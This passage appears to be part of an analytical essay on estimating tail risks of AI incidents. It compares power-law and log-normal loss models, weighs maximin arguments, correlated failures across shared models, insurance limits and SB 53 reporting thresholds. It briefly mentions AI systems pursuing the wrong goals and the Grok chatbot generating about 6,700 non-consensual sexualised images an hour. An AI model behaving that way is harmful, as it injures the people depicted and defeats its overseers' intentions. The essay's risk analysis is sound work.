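If severities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, then among the last n events and the next n, the most severe is equally likely to be any of the 2n. It therefore falls among the next n with probability one half, whether the distribution is a power law, a log-normal or an exponential.

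The size of the jump does depend on the tail. Under a power law, the chance that the largest of n events stays below x is about exp(−n (x/x_min)^(−a)) for large n. If M is that largest event, n (M/x_min)^(−a) therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Let E₁ be this quantity for the last n events and E₂ for the next n. The new record is more than k times the old one when E₂ < k^(−a) E₁, and for two independent exponentials the probability of this is

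1/(1 + k^a)

The table applies the formula and gives the corresponding chances for three thin-tailed distributions, with 1,498 past and 1,498 future events.

| Distribution of severity | Beats the old record | By more than 10 times | By more than 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.7 | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Log-normal, σ = 3.3 | 50% | 7% | 0.4% |
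| Log-normal, σ = 1.4 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| Exponential | 50% | 1 in 10^22 | effectively zero |

The log-normal with σ = 3.3 is thin-tailed, but it gives a higher chance of a tenfold or hundredfold jump than the power law with a = 1.5. For events of this size, it is more useful to know a tail's parameters than whether it is fat or thin.

Growth in the number of incidents also makes a large jump more likely. If the next period brings c times as many events, the chance that the record rises by more than a factor of k becomes 1/(1 + k^a/c). If the number of events grows 3.77-fold, as in Trout and colleagues' incident index, and the distribution stays the same, the chance of a new record is 79 percent. The chance of a tenfold jump is 43 percent at a = 0.7 and 11 percent at a = 1.5.

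### Whether the ignorance is symmetric

The data cannot establish whether the tail is fat or thin. Even a small probability of a fat tail can account for most of the risk, so the two possibilities do not necessarily deserve equal weight in a decision.

In the earlier comparison of tail models, the chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold was 1 in 1,000 under a power law with a = 1 and 1 in 1.2 million under a log-normal with σ = 1.4. Someone who gives the power law only a 10 percent chance of being right should put the overall chance at about 1 in 10,000, and 99 percent of that comes from the power law. To get the overall chance below 1 in a million, they would have to be more than 99.98 percent sure that the power law is wrong, which no incident record could justify.

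The problem is that the same reasoning applies to indices below a = 1. Giving even a 1 percent chance to an index of 0.3, which is also hard to rule out from the record of AI incidents, raises the overall chance to about 1 in 740. The heaviest tail that anyone is willing to consider therefore determines the estimate. The calculation is a good argument against confidently dismissing the risk of catastrophe, but it can't produce a trustworthy probability without outside reasons to limit the index or the largest possible event.

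Tokson (2024), a law professor, thinks such reasons exist. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* responds to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject" and that history offers no guide to extinction by AI. Tokson breaks the extinction scenario into parts that have precedents. AI already outperforms people in narrow fields, existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of the parts gives an estimate for the whole scenario.

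The precedents make the scenario understandable, but multiplying the probabilities of its parts compounds their uncertainty. If each of three parts could plausibly have a probability from 10 to 50 percent, the product ranges from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. This range excludes zero but is too wide to determine how much a society should spend on prevention.

### The case for caution and the replies to it

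Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. It is appealing because it requires no probabilities. If regulators restrict AI and the danger proves small, society loses some of the benefits for a while, but if they do nothing and the danger proves real, the loss may be permanent.

Maximin's weakness is that it leads to the same choice whether the worst case has a probability of 10 percent or 1 in 10 billion. Tokson limits it to "nontrivial" risks, but deciding which risks are nontrivial requires judging their probability. Precaution can also have a bad worst case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It argues instead for resilience,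 meaning preparations that limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

The advance of AI is another reason for caution, because it makes old loss data a poor guide to new systems. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. *AI as Normal Technology* argues, however, that harm comes from deployment, which is slow. Hospitals, banks and regulators limit how fast AI enters dangerous work, and companies learn from failures such as a widely used sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

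Those figures are now old, and Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. The argument from slow adoption is also much stronger for hospitals than for criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval to use a model that finds software flaws.

When many companies rely on the same AI model, their combined losses can be extreme even if each company's own losses are thin-tailed. Suppose 3,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 30 companies fail in a typical year, and more than 60 fail less than once in a million years. If the companies instead rely on three models, with 1,000 companies on each, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance a year of a defect that causes all its users to fail, the average annual loss is still $30 million,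 but about one year in 34 brings a loss of at least $1 billion. These losses don't follow a power law, because they can never exceed $3 billion a year, but they could still bankrupt an insurer that covered all the companies with $500 million in reserves.

Engineers guard against single failures with redundancy. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that nobody can show that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely, so it proposes designs in which the outcome becomes unacceptable only if many systems fail together. Redundancy gives much less protection when the backups share a model, because one flaw can make them all fail. If five independent systems each fail with a probability of 1 percent, all five fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the five are copies of one model, and a shared flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making them all fail, joint failure is 10 million times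 as likely.

Adaptation is perhaps the best argument against expecting a catastrophe. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, US markets introduced curbs such as circuit breakers. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, explains why this may not be enough. In its example, a fire insurer faces a $5 million fire about once a year, a $25 million fire about once a decade, and larger ones more rarely. After each fire, the insurer fixes the cause. Within decades it has eliminated 95 percent of the fires, but the expected loss remains infinite because the rarest fires have different causes and haven't happened yet. The repairs have also removed the smaller fires that served as warnings.

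The example assumes its conclusion in two places. First, it assumes an infinite expected loss, but the two fire sizes it gives would imply a tail index of about 1.4, at which the expected loss is finite. An infinite loss requires a heavier tail among the larger fires. Second, it assumes that fixing small fires does not prevent large ones, which is false if they share causes. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* doubts that the power law is the right picture for AI and suggests a threshold instead, because many uses of AI have little economic value until the system is highly reliable. Adaptation works well for harms that recur and leave time for repair. How well it protects against a first disaster depends on whether smaller harms share that disaster's causes.

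### Choices that hold under several tails

A decision-maker who doesn't know how fat the tail is can check whether a policy is worthwhile under each plausible tail. Suppose that ten AI-related losses above $1 billion occur in a decade, that a loss above $1 trillion would cost the economy $3 trillion in total, and that a rule would halve the chance of such a loss.

| Tail of losses above $1 billion | Chance of a $1 trillion loss in the decade | Value of the rule |
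|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.7 | 7.7% | $115 billion |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1% | $15 billion |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.4 | 1 in 120,000 | $12 million |

A rule that cost $10 million would be worthwhile in every row of the table, one that cost $5 billion only under the power laws, and one that cost $200 billion in none of them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that the US would lose about $200 billion over a decade if poor insurance slowed the adoption of AI. The table counts only money, and including deaths would justify more expensive rules. Even so, the dispute over tails seems to matter mainly for measures of intermediate cost. Reporting requirements, tests before release and emergency plans can be cheap enough to be worthwhile under any of these tails, especially since they also reduce ordinary harms.

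Some rules take effect only after harm occurs. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or property damage above $1 billion. Even under a fat tail, such rules can work in one respect, because the first event to cross the threshold would almost certainly be a warning rather than a catastrophe. With a tail index of 0.7, only one in 126 events above the 50-death threshold would kill more than 50,000 people. With an index of 1.4, such events would be even rarer.

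Such rules fail when the catastrophe and the warnings come from different processes, or when the harm never appears as a single event. Gomez and colleagues point to the Grok chatbot, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. No single image would come near a threshold for severe harm. They also note that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and by then the weights may be impossible to recover.

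They recommend triggers that don't require harm to have occurred, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. For continuing harms, they suggest monitoring rates and acting on abnormal changes. Rates are much easier to estimate than tails. If a country normally has 100 incidents of some kind a year, a rise to 200 would be easy to detect, but a fall in the tail index from 1 to 0.7 would be hard to detect from 20 large events, since the standard error alone is about 0.2.

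### What insurers can cover

A policy limit protects an insurer against much of the uncertainty about the tail. Suppose that losses start at $1 million and a policy pays at most $100 million. The average payment per claim is $10.9 million under a power law with a = 0.7, $5.6 million with a = 1, and $4.8 million under a log-normal with σ = 1.4. Without the limit, the average is infinite under both power laws and $4.9 million under the log-normal. With the limit, the highest and lowest averages differ by a factor of about two, which a higher premium can cover.

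Limits on individual policies don't protect an insurer when one failure triggers many policies at once. If a defect in one model triggered 1,000 such policies, the insurer could owe $100 billion. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers until they can model them, and to track how much of their business depends on each provider. Most insurers can't yet do so. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither priced nor excluded it. When insurers exclude these losses, their customers or the government bear them.

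Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers on the model of nuclear power, with strict but capped liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that compulsory cover for catastrophic risks would be the largest departure from current practice, "for better or worse". AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. A cap or a bond fixes the maximum payment, but its fair price still depends on the tail. A bond triggered by a $1 trillion loss would have a 7.7 percent chance of paying out within a decade under the top row of the table above, and a 1 in 120,000 chance under the bottom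 row.

### Capability tests and written scenarios

Capability tests can show whether a route to disaster exists before anyone has taken it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. The result is direct evidence about one way AI could cause a disaster, which no count of past incidents could provide, but it applies only to the models of that time.

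Passing every test also doesn't rule out rare catastrophic failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a model has too many possible inputs for testers to search them all. The limit of 3/n applies here as well. A model that passes a million randomly chosen tests could still fail catastrophically on three requests in a million, or 3,000 a day if it handles a billion requests daily. Testers who deliberately search for dangerous inputs can find failures that random tests would miss, but they can't estimate a failure rate from an unsuccessful search.

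Carpenter and colleagues propose written scenarios to counter what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible. They base the proposal on a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one team would write a detailed scenario and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. A public agency or other body would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next scenario.

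The detail in a scenario can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, or show that a frightening story requires several unlikely steps. Each scenario also identifies points where someone could intervene, which is useful even if its estimated probability is wrong. But the underwriters' probabilities are judgements, and the mathematical model that combines them assumes that the average loss is finite. That assumption rules out a tail index of 1 or below, so the procedure can't show whether AI harms have such an index.
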